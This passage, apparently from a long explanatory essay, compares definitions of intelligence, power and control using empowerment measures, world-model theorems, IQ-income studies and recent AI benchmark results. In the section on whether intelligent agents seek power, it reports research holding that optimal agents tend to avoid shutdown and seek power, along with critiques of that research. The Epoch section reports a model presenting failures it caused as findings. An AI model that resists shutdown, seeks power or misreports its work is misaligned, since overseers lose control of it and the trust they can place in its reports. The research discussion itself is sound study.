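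Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the depth of goals the agents could handle.

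The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach immediately after its first action, even if its policy can't be used to infer anything about the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. Roughly, someone choosing between two switches needs to know which is more likely to work, but not whether the chances are 51% and 50% or 99% and 1%. Planning a sequence of steps requires knowing more than which action is likelier to work, because whether to try a risky shortcut depends on how risky it is.

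Cifuentes (2026) shows in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the agent needs much less generality than the original theorem assumed. Each goal can offer just two simple alternatives, such as "the door opens three times in a row" or "it fails once". If the door opens 70% of the time, a perfect agent chooses three openings (probability 0.34) over one failure (0.30). If the goal requires four openings, their probability drops to 0.24 and the agent chooses the failure. Those two choices alone show that the door opens between 68% and 72% of the time.

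Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and to agents that can't fully observe their environment. In the second extension, the goals still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent could achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result can fail. For example, when every state looks the same, an agent can achieve such goals perfectly without knowing anything about how the states change.

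### Breadth, depth and storage

These results show that a system needs a model because of the range of goals it must achieve, not because it exercises control. Suppose a householder wants her house warm by 7 a.m., in addition to a steady 68°F the rest of the day. At 5 a.m., her heating system has to choose whether to run the furnace alone or start an expensive electric heater as well. The rule "heat when cold" is no longer enough, because the right choice depends on how fast the house warms up. The system needs more information about the house for each new goal of this kind, even if it holds the temperature no more steadily than an ordinary thermostat.

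Breadth can also mean coping with different environments, as in Legg and Hutter's definition, and this seems to require more. Richens and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. In a building where smoke and alarms always occur together, an agent can reach its goals without knowing which causes the other. But if someone disconnects the alarm, the agent needs to know that this won't stop the smoke.

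Having a model is still not the same as being intelligent. The proofs use only the agent's policy, so they apply equally to a stored table that lists the right action for every goal and history. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Researchers also use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they apply it to video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing a model implicitly.

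The table and a planner differ mostly in size. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, a complete model needs at most $20 \times 5 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ probabilities. A table with an entry for every sequence of ten states and actions could need $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, entries for each goal. Real brains and computers have limited storage, which is a strong reason for them to store the model and work out actions when needed. This supports Yudkowsky's and Chollet's view that efficiency belongs in the definition of intelligence, since a definition based on breadth alone doesn't distinguish the table from the planner.

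A single final goal can demand as much breadth and intelligence as many separate ones if there are enough different obstacles on the way to it. Flint's builders have only one goal, a house that matches the blueprint. To reach it they have to lay foundations, replace missing materials and decide what to do when it rains, and they can't know in advance which of these problems will come up. The thermostat also faces many disturbances, but it can respond to an open window and a cold night in exactly the same way.

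## Whether intelligence can exist without power

Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave. Patel mentions him in the May 2026 essay that used Stalin as the test case for defining intelligence as goal achievement. If intelligence and power were the same thing, Trevithick's lack of power would mean he also lacked intelligence, which is hard to believe of the engine's inventor.

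### Authority and trust

Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives him a great deal of authority. A president starts with an army, unlike Go players, who start with an empty board. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us about power because their designers wanted strategic reasoning to decide who wins.

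Developers are making AI models smarter by training them on specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he also doubts that this kind of improvement is strongly correlated with power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

Some readers replied that intelligence can still be a major cause of power, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose power and IQ both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, which is high for data about people. Someone whose power is one in a million is 4.75 standard deviations above the mean in power, but their expected IQ is only half as far above the mean, at about 136. A one-in-a-million IQ is about 171. The most powerful people would usually be bright but almost never the brightest, because charisma, ambition, willingness to take risks and luck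 also matter.

Another reader asked whether Trump would be more effective with ten extra IQ points. Someone else bet that he would have been much worse at gaining power, because he would have paused to think, and pausing looks weak in a televised debate. Nobody can test this, so a single career can tell us little about how intelligence affects power.

Other replies question whether comparisons among people apply to AI, since people are similar enough in intelligence that other differences determine who leads. The gap between people and lions is much larger, and people decide where lions live. A reply to a forum copy of the essay adds that developers can run thousands of nearly identical copies of one model. A head of government usually isn't a physicist and may have little idea what a physicist could make possible. One model could understand both physics and government, and its copies could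 cooperate better than people do.

This is a good objection to Patel's forecast, but it doesn't show that intelligence is power. According to the same reply, such systems would gain control of the physical world only if people create them and give them the opportunity. A thousand copies on a sealed computer would lack that opportunity but be just as intelligent. Another reader expects intelligence and power to be more closely linked in AI than in people, because the institutions that make models smarter also put them to work in business, defence and government. That seems likely, but the link would then depend on people deciding to give the models access.

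### Money, charisma and a chess computer

In 2008, Hanson asked how intelligence differs from wealth and power, an earlier form of Patel's objection. One commenter answered that wealth is a way to outsource intelligence. Instead of designing a phone, you can buy one that clever engineers designed. But the buyer is then relying on the engineers' intelligence and doesn't become any cleverer by paying them.

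In a harder example from the same discussion, a village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about outcomes that Einstein can't, because of what he knows rather than any office he holds. If knowledge is part of an agent's policy, his policy has improved. Legg and Hutter's measure handles this fairly well, because the password is useless in nearly all the environments they include, so learning it would hardly change his score.

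In a later exchange, a critic of their definition pointed out that a billion dollars would help almost anyone, in any country and any job, between 1900 and 2020. That is a wider range of environments than the range in which it helps to know when US presidents were born, although people often count such knowledge as part of intelligence. A defender replied that having a billion dollars is a fact about the state of the world. An agent brings only its policy to each new environment, not its money.

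The critic then asked about charisma and physical strength, which seem to belong to a person as much as intelligence does. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment determines what happens when an agent pushes a door, so strength is part of the environment. The part of charisma that consists of knowing what to say to a nervous voter belongs to the policy, while a pleasant voice belongs to the environment. The defender conceded that the boundary blurs for agents that are physically part of their world, such as humans, because the brain that chooses the words is as much a part of the body as the throat.

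Another commenter in 2008 wondered whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if no human were there to move its pieces. Someone replied by asking how you could then tell it apart from a heavy metal box. Someone else joked that a tree near his home was an excellent chess player, if only it could communicate.

Deep Blue and the tree differ even when nobody is observing them, though the joke raises a fair question about evidence. If you attached a screen to Deep Blue, it would show good moves. To get good moves from the tree, you would have to attach something that could already play chess. The disconnected computer therefore keeps its skill but has no power over the game. The same conclusion follows from McCarthy's definition, which counts only the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

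Deep Blue still controls its own calculation, because it selects which sequences of moves to examine and which to abandon. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good prediction always involves some steering of this kind. If they are right, every intelligent system has some control, but control over one's own thoughts is much less than what people usually mean by power.

### Averaging over positions

Suppose two planners each try to achieve their goals from a rich position, with money and allies, and from a poor one. These are their success rates:

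| | Rich position | Poor position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Strong planner | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.725 |

If the weak planner is rich and the strong planner is poor, their success rates are 0.80 and 0.50, and an observer would wrongly rank the weak planner higher. Averaged over both positions, the strong planner's success rate is 0.725 and the weak planner's is 0.50. In the forum essay's terms, the success rate in a single position is effective intelligence, and the average is closer to intrinsic intelligence.

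Legg and Hutter's formula averages in this way, so it largely answers Patel. His word "domains" could be misread as counting success at different kinds of task from a single position of power. Stalin could get a canal dug, a film banned or a rival shot, but he did all of these as ruler of the Soviet Union. The formula doesn't allow this misreading, because it measures how his policy would do from a great many positions, and in most of them he would have no secret police.

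Stalin might still score well under Legg and Hutter's definition. He was a cobbler's son who outmanoeuvred better-known revolutionaries, and a talent for winning allies and noticing threats would help in many environments that contain other agents. Patel distinguishes power from the ability to work with abstract concepts, but the definition doesn't favour abstract reasoning over political judgement. Stalin's score would reflect the skill that helped him rise, but not the office he reached.

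In the table, the strong planner does better from both positions, so the order is the same however the positions are weighted. Real people are often harder to compare. Suppose a courtier succeeds 97% of the time from a rich position and 10% of the time from a poor one. The courtier has a higher average than the strong planner only if more than 95% of the weight is on rich positions. This is a small version of the problem with Legg and Hutter's reference machine.

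The averages are also hard to observe. Stalin lived only once, and able rivals with equally good policies may have died early through bad luck. Exams and IQ tests partly solve this problem by putting everyone in the same position, with the same time limit and no helpers, but this is possible only for short tasks, and nobody can remove the effects of schooling.

### Measuring a position

Researchers can also do the opposite and measure a position without judging the agent that occupies it. One such measure is empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) opens with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it gives them more options. The same measure applies to money in the bank, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium.

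Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what its sensors will later detect. If $A$ is the action, $S'$ is the later sensor reading and $p(a)$ is a way of choosing actions, then

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S') .$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information from Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, but it relates the agent's actions to the resulting state of the world. When each action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

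In Salge and colleagues' example, an agent in a maze can move north, east, south or west, or stay where it is. On open floor it can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. In a dead end it can only stay or go back, so it can reach two cells and its empowerment is 1 bit. With walls on all four sides, its empowerment is 0 bits. Over five steps there are 3,125 possible sequences of moves, but on open floor they lead to only 61 different cells. Sequences that end in the same cell count once, so the empowerment is $\log_2 61$, or 5.9 bits.

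The strong planner and the weak planner would have the same empowerment in the same cell, because the formula depends only on what an agent could do, not on what it would do. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the interface between an agent's body and its environment. A brilliant agent in a walled-in cell is therefore a precise example of intelligence without power, at least over its location.

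Empowerment also doesn't depend on a person's goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with a measure based on a person's chance of attaining each of several goals if she pursued it. The two measures can differ greatly. A prisoner gets nearly 10 bits of empowerment from a control panel that sets a lamp to any of 1,000 colours and only 1 bit from a switch that opens or closes her cell door, but she would surely prefer the switch.

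Even influence over the right things may not be enough to achieve a goal. Suppose someone has rewired the lift in an eight-storey building so that each button takes passengers one floor too high, and the top button takes them to the bottom. Passengers can still reach all eight floors, so their empowerment is 3 bits, as before. But a visitor who presses the number of the floor she wants will never arrive there. Once she works out the pattern, she can reach whichever floor she wants, although the lift has not changed. Her chance of achieving her goals depends on both the lift and what she knows about it.

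Success does, however, require influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a chain of inequalities which implies that a person who could be sure of attaining any one of $N$ mutually exclusive goals must have at least $\log_2 N$ bits of empowerment. For the eight floors, that is 3 bits. In their simulations of random environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. A person who can reliably achieve many goals therefore has power, but someone can lack power and still have a policy that would achieve those goals from a better position.

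### Power as average achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, bring goals into the measure by averaging over them. They define an agent's power in a state as the reward it could expect from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions, if it followed the best policy for each one. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

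Here $s$ is the current state, $R$ is a reward function drawn at random, and $V^*_R$ is the total reward the best policy would earn. The discount rate $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

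Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and an agent can move in one step to any of $k$ states and stay there. Its power is the average value of the highest reward among those $k$ states, which is $k/(k+1)$. One option gives 0.5, two give 0.67 and ten give 0.91. Doubling the number of options always adds 1 bit of empowerment, but adds less and less power in this sense, because an agent with ten options can usually already reach a state with a high reward.

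Turner and colleagues also criticize the usual form of empowerment for considering only the final state. For example, a traveller might have soup or salad for lunch and fish or pasta for dinner. In one hotel her lunch order determines her dinner, and in another she chooses each separately. In both hotels she has two possible lunches and two possible dinners, so her empowerment is 1 bit whether we look ahead to lunch or to dinner. But she can have four combinations of meals in the second hotel and only two in the first. Turner and colleagues' measure differs between the two hotels, as does the version of empowerment that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, which counts whole sequences of states.

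Power in this sense is nearly the reverse of Legg and Hutter's intelligence. Their formula scores an agent by fixing its policy and averaging over environments, while Turner and colleagues score a position by assuming the agent acts optimally from there and averaging over goals.

Assuming perfect play is awkward when the player is a person. Some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues therefore replace the best policy with the best one the agent knows about. In their example, the left-hand path leads to two end states that are easy to find, and the right-hand path leads to three, two of which require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With random rewards from 0 to 1, a perfect player has a power of 0.67 on the left and 0.75 on the right. An agent that can find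 only the easy end states still has 0.67 on the left but has 0.5 on the right.

So a more knowledgeable agent can have more power in the same position, and two agents can disagree about which position is more powerful without either being wrong. When we measure what real agents can do, power depends partly on intelligence. It also depends on the available options, since even a perfect player has a power of just 0.5 when there is only one place to go.

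### Whether intelligent agents seek power

An intelligent agent without power might try to get some. Turner and colleagues tried to show when seeking power is the best choice, using optimal policies to stand in for high intelligence. Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good or enter a room with two places where it can stay forever, and only its final state matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three end states. Switching off is best in two and entering the room is best in four. Any assignment that favours switching off can be changed into one that favours the room by swapping two of the rewards.

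Their theorems generalize this exchange. If the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, then under certain conditions on the environment, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. For example, in a version of Pac-Man without its usual score, most reward functions make it best for a patient agent to avoid immediate death, because a live player can reach thousands of other lasting states. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

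Gaining power isn't always worthwhile. One example environment works roughly like a choice between two roads. The direct road leads to two towns, while a detour leads to the same two and one more. The detour offers more power (0.75 compared with 0.67), but it is the best choice only if the additional town is the best destination, which is true for a third of the goals.

The theorems also assume that the agent can observe everything and has an optimal policy, neither of which is usually true in practice. Turner and colleagues say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, and Turner later called the focus on optimal policies misleading. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the optimality requirement and shows that similar tendencies arise in many decision procedures whose target can be changed. *Power-seeking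 can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an agent that can choose to shut down in a new situation. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and another state can leave every reward in the training data unchanged, so the data can't show which of the two the agent will prefer.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent acts on its actual values, and that counting rearrangements of those values reveals little about its behaviour. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. His Dreamland example replaces the robot's "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which it counts sheep and which it can never leave. If there are eight such states and still only two in the room, the same counting argument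 implies that the robot would choose Dreamland for eight goals in ten.

Defenders could answer that a sensible robot would see all the sheep-counting states as nearly the same. Thorstad is somewhat sympathetic, but he points out that this answer gives up counting states, which was the reason for expecting the robot to avoid shutdown. His criticism of the counting seems right, but it doesn't refute the simpler point that an agent with almost any unfinished task has a reason to keep working on it.

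*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reaches a more moderate conclusion. If one choice offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to take it. But most real choices, like the one between a boat and a truck, close some options as they open others, and often neither choice gives more power than the other. The prediction that agents will seek power is more reliable for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power, since that would let it achieve whatever it wanted.

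These results concern what a capable agent would try to get, so they don't show that intelligence and power are identical. An agent locked in a room may have no way to get out, even if it follows an optimal policy.

### How much power intelligence brings people

In general, we should expect intelligence to bring some power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* explains that free information never reduces the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, because the agent can always ignore it. Better reasoning helps in the same way if it extracts more information from the same evidence. How much power intelligence adds in practice is an empirical question, and income is the most common, though imperfect, stand-in for power.

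In *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2007), Tarmo Strenze combined studies that followed people over time and found that intelligence correlated at 0.56 with later education and 0.43 with occupational status, but only about 0.20 with income. Test scores therefore account for about 4% of the variation in income (0.20 squared). If intelligence had the same correlation with power, people with one-in-a-million power would have an average IQ of about 114.

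Wealth may be linked even more weakly to intelligence. In *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (2007), Jay Zagorsky found that each additional IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year among Americans born around 1960, after adjusting for other factors. He found no statistically clear relationship between IQ and wealth.

The relationship between cognitive ability and wages may also change among the highest earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a military entrance test. Ability rose with wages up to around €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

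These results support Patel, with some caveats. Many able people choose research or teaching over money, so income understates what they could have earned. Test scores and a single year's income are noisy measures, which weakens any correlation between them. All the studies compare people with each other, so they can't show what a much larger difference in intelligence would do.

Patel thinks the link between intelligence and power is stronger for whole societies. He relies on the economist Garett Jones, who argues that people in societies with higher test scores save more and cooperate better, so much of the benefit of one person's intelligence goes to others. Trevithick died poor, but Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire. In *IQ in the production function* (2010), Jones and Joel Schneider found that one extra point in a country's average IQ predicted about 1% higher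 wages for its emigrants to the United States. They estimated that the direct effect of differences in national average IQ on workers' productivity could explain about a sixth of the world's income inequality, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The national figures behind such estimates are much less reliable than the individual ones. The best-known collection, by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen (2002), had test results for only 81 of its 185 countries and estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. Some of the samples were small or unrepresentative. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70, but Jelte Wicherts and colleagues systematically reviewed the published studies in 2010 and found an average of about 82 by British norms. They also questioned whether the tests measure the same thing in populations with different schooling.

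Richer countries can afford better schools, food and health care, all of which raise test scores, and average scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century. The correlation between national scores and wealth therefore can't show how much of the wealth came from intelligence. Even if Jones is right, his argument explains how a society gains power from its clever members, many of whom may gain little themselves.

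### Where prediction runs out

Some systems limit what intelligence can achieve from any position. In chaotic systems, for example, long-range prediction is impossible in practice. Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts illustrated this in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), with a ball bouncing between three round bumpers. Each bounce multiplies any uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. If you know the position to within the width of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ metres, then after 12 bounces the uncertainty is

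$$5^{12} \times 10^{-10} \approx 0.024 \text{ metres},$$

which is about the size of a bumper. Measuring a thousand times more precisely, if that were possible, would allow only about four more bounces. A better mind can use the available information more efficiently, but it can't supply the missing decimal places.

One reply is that good pinball players don't need to predict 12 bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still and shoot again, which removes the accumulated uncertainty. Physicists can do something similar without stopping the motion. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to keep a chaotic system on a regular path by waiting until it comes close to that path and then giving it small nudges. The method requires knowing how the system behaves near the path, but not forecasting its behavior far ahead.

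By Touchette and Lloyd's reasoning, a controller that corrects the ball after every bounce needs at least $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3, bits of new information each time to stop the uncertainty from growing. That is not much information, but the controller also needs a sensor, a flipper and enough time to use them. A brilliant forecaster who may only watch the table can't affect the ball, so even an average player with a hand on each flipper can do more to keep it in play.

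## What competence at concrete tasks shows

Chess has no measurement error, so looking further ahead turns almost directly into control of the board, and the best programs control it better than any person. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A lead of $d$ rating points converts into the share of the available points the stronger player should win, with a draw worth half a point:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}} .$$

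Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 is the highest chess rating a person has reached, while the best programs are rated above 3,600 on engine lists. The two scales come from separate pools of players, so the gap is only approximate, but an engine with a rating lead of 700 would be expected to score about 98% of the points in a match.

A chess engine has a great deal of control in the engineer's sense, since it reaches a won position despite an opponent who is trying to prevent it, but it can do nothing else. Yudkowsky's example of the wooden wagon supposes that the system has hands and the goal of building a wagon. A chess engine with both still could not work out how to build one, so it lacks more than power. Yudkowsky's definition and Legg and Hutter's both account for the engine's narrowness because they require breadth. Someone who says that intelligence is control has to require breadth too, or accept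 that a chess engine is more intelligent than Carlsen.

Skill at chess is some evidence of a person's general ability, because people learn chess with the same brain they use for everything else. A machine can be built for chess alone, so we can't draw the same inference from its skill. Suppose you are playing an unknown program online that you think is equally likely to be a specialized engine or a general-purpose AI model. If engines beat you 99% of the time and general models beat you 50% of the time, losing should lower your estimate that the program is general from 50% to about 34%.

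Success at a task is stronger evidence of intelligence when the system wasn't built for that task. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best AI models went from struggling at the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. These models also write essays and software, so their wins show that a general system can become good at a particular game. But we can't tell from the wins how much the models had learned about the game in training.

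### Winning outside the rules

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky gives another reason for not measuring intelligence by chess. He observes that in real life, taking the opponent's queen off the board or shooting the opponent is creative rather than illegal. Shooting someone is against the law, but the rules of chess don't physically prevent it. A chess engine chooses among a few dozen legal moves, while a person at the same board could also offer a bribe, start an argument or set off the fire alarm.

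Whether such a shortcut works depends on the goal. If a player wants to win the tournament, taking the queen illegally will fail, because the arbiter will award the game to her opponent. If she wants to get home early, it may work well. If she wants to win a fair game of chess, breaking the rules cannot achieve that, because following them is part of the goal. "Winning" can refer to any of these goals, and the possible outcomes rank differently under each.

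Yudkowsky saw that intelligence is hard to test if shortcuts count as intelligent. A test needs a fixed way of scoring, and a resourceful system may find a way to score well that the examiner never considered. The examiner can forbid every method except the intended one, but then the test restricts the system to set rules, as a board game does. If she allows any method, a high score may not show the ability she wanted to measure.

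### Cognitive tasks and the uninterested child

The AI researcher Richard Ngo defines intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. He intended this as a more accessible version of Legg and Hutter's definition, in which each environment includes the reward and so already amounts to a task. Ngo added the word "cognitive" so that an agent would not count as more intelligent just for being physically stronger.

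One critic thought that Ngo's wording had changed the meaning. Suppose a child with no interest in puzzles works through Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which you choose the missing piece of a pattern. If she gets them right, she has done well on a cognitive task, but it is less clear that she has achieved a goal, because it was the examiner who wanted correct answers. Ngo pointed out in reply that the goals in Legg and Hutter's environments also come from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter would therefore credit her as well.

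A student who could solve every puzzle on a test might tick boxes at random because he is bored and would rather be outside. Legg and Hutter's framework doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that the agent always wants the reward. They and Ngo could define "ability" as what he would do if he tried, but his score doesn't reveal that. If each puzzle has eight possible answers, guessing gets only about one in eight right, so a high score is good evidence of ability. A low score is harder to interpret, because it could come from inability, boredom or a misunderstanding of the instructions.

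The same critic worried that judging intelligence by results makes intelligence beneficial by definition, when it should be an open question whether being smarter helps. People may prefer to do business with someone who is visibly not clever enough to cheat them. In a world full of people with this preference, the less clever agent would do better and so would count as more intelligent under the definition. Ngo agreed that a definition based on results could diverge from our intuitions about which mental processes are intelligent, and he thought a definition based on processes such as planning and abstraction would eventually be more useful.

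Other writers define general AI by tasks but use human experts as the standard. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines it as an AI that can match most human experts at nearly any intellectual work done on a computer. He deliberately leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. He judges that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, "almost" meets this definition, with gaps that are hard to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

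### Trying to automate an office

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the output against the requirements it applies to employees. A model's score is the share of those requirements that its work met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65% each.

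That doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job. All of the work would have been sent back if a person had submitted it, and the requirements the models met may have been the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Astra acted and observed the result, as any controller does, but it mistook an effect of its own action for a fact about the models it was testing.

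In a new round in November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

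They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This may be the most serious fault for control. A thermostat that reads 68°F in a cold room won't turn on the furnace, and similarly, a model that ranks its own draft best has no basis for improving it.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch maintains the list. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the testers remove tasks as models master them, the remaining tasks will always make the models look unready.

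These tests suit definitions based on goal achievement, because someone wanted a result and judged whether the model had delivered it. They are awkward for any definition that relies on average scores, since a report that meets 65% of the requirements may be useless to the person who ordered it. Legg and Hutter can answer that this depends on the reward. An environment that rewarded each requirement would give GPT-6.2 Astra 0.65, while one that rewarded only finished work would give it nearly zero. Their sum includes both environments, so the definition allows for the difference, but it doesn't determine which score better reflects the model's intelligence.

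### Two models that tie

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are 17 points apart on Epoch's work tasks but roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale and so can hide large differences. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks the index down by subject for the previous pair of models.

| | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
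|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

Astra led overall while trailing in software, so a buyer who only needed a programmer would have chosen the model with the lower total.

A different selection of work can also reverse the order of the newer pair. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks, although they consider it bad at software engineering. The tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, and left out others, such as government and real estate. They call Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and say it is already not worth its price for many tasks.

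The difficulty with Legg and Hutter's reference machine also arises in practice. Both testers can grade every task correctly and still disagree about which model is better, because they gave weight to different kinds of work. Yudkowsky's fallback, a partial ordering, fits this evidence better. If each model does better at some kinds of work, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent, though both can still rank above an older model that does worse at everything.

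Yudkowsky's definition counts efficiency, so a model that gets slightly better results at several times the cost isn't necessarily more intelligent. But a model's price also depends on the developer's profit margin and electricity prices, which have nothing to do with how intelligent the model is.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

An employer also wants to know whether a system will do the same task correctly tomorrow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but keep the same logic. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

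If a model gets $c$ of its six answers right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}} .$$

If five answers are correct, the result is 5/15, or 33%, although the model's ordinary accuracy is 83%. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of getting all 16 answers right.

| Model | One answer | Four answers to one question | All 16 answers in a family |
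|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single answers and averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being correct, they would have got all 16 right 61% of the time. They did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

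A user can work around a mistake that a model always makes, but only if she knows about it. Testing the model on a similar question often doesn't reveal the mistake. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families of four similar questions with any failure had failures on just one question. Someone who checked only the other three would have concluded that the model could do the task.

Reliability is one of the main differences between Chin and colleagues' definition of control and Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, and these results show how much it can matter. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single answer but by 29.4 points when all 16 answers must be right. However, Legg and Hutter's measure can still reward reliability, provided that enough of the environments demand it. A job with 16 steps, in which one mistake ruins the result, is itself an environment,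 and an agent's expected reward there depends on getting every step right.

The results don't show that the models are less reliable than people. Four people each answered every original question once, and 90.8% of their answers were correct, even after Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that more than one of the four got wrong. A person who was right 90.8% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time. Nobody gave people the repeated test, so their actual rate is unknown. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be on everyday questions.

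The models' mistakes also differ from people's. Before removing the harder questions, Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions (76% correct) and best on questions about images (84%). On the final set, the models scored 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions and 83% on questions about images. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the kinds of question that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. An examiner who sees a person solve difficult logic problems can safely assume that the person can also count mugs, but can't safely assume this of a model.

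This is awkward for the human ability profile that Hendrycks and colleagues use, because its categories come from patterns in human test results. They can answer that they report abilities separately because of the differences between them. But a category such as visual processing could still combine skills that occur together in people but not in machines.

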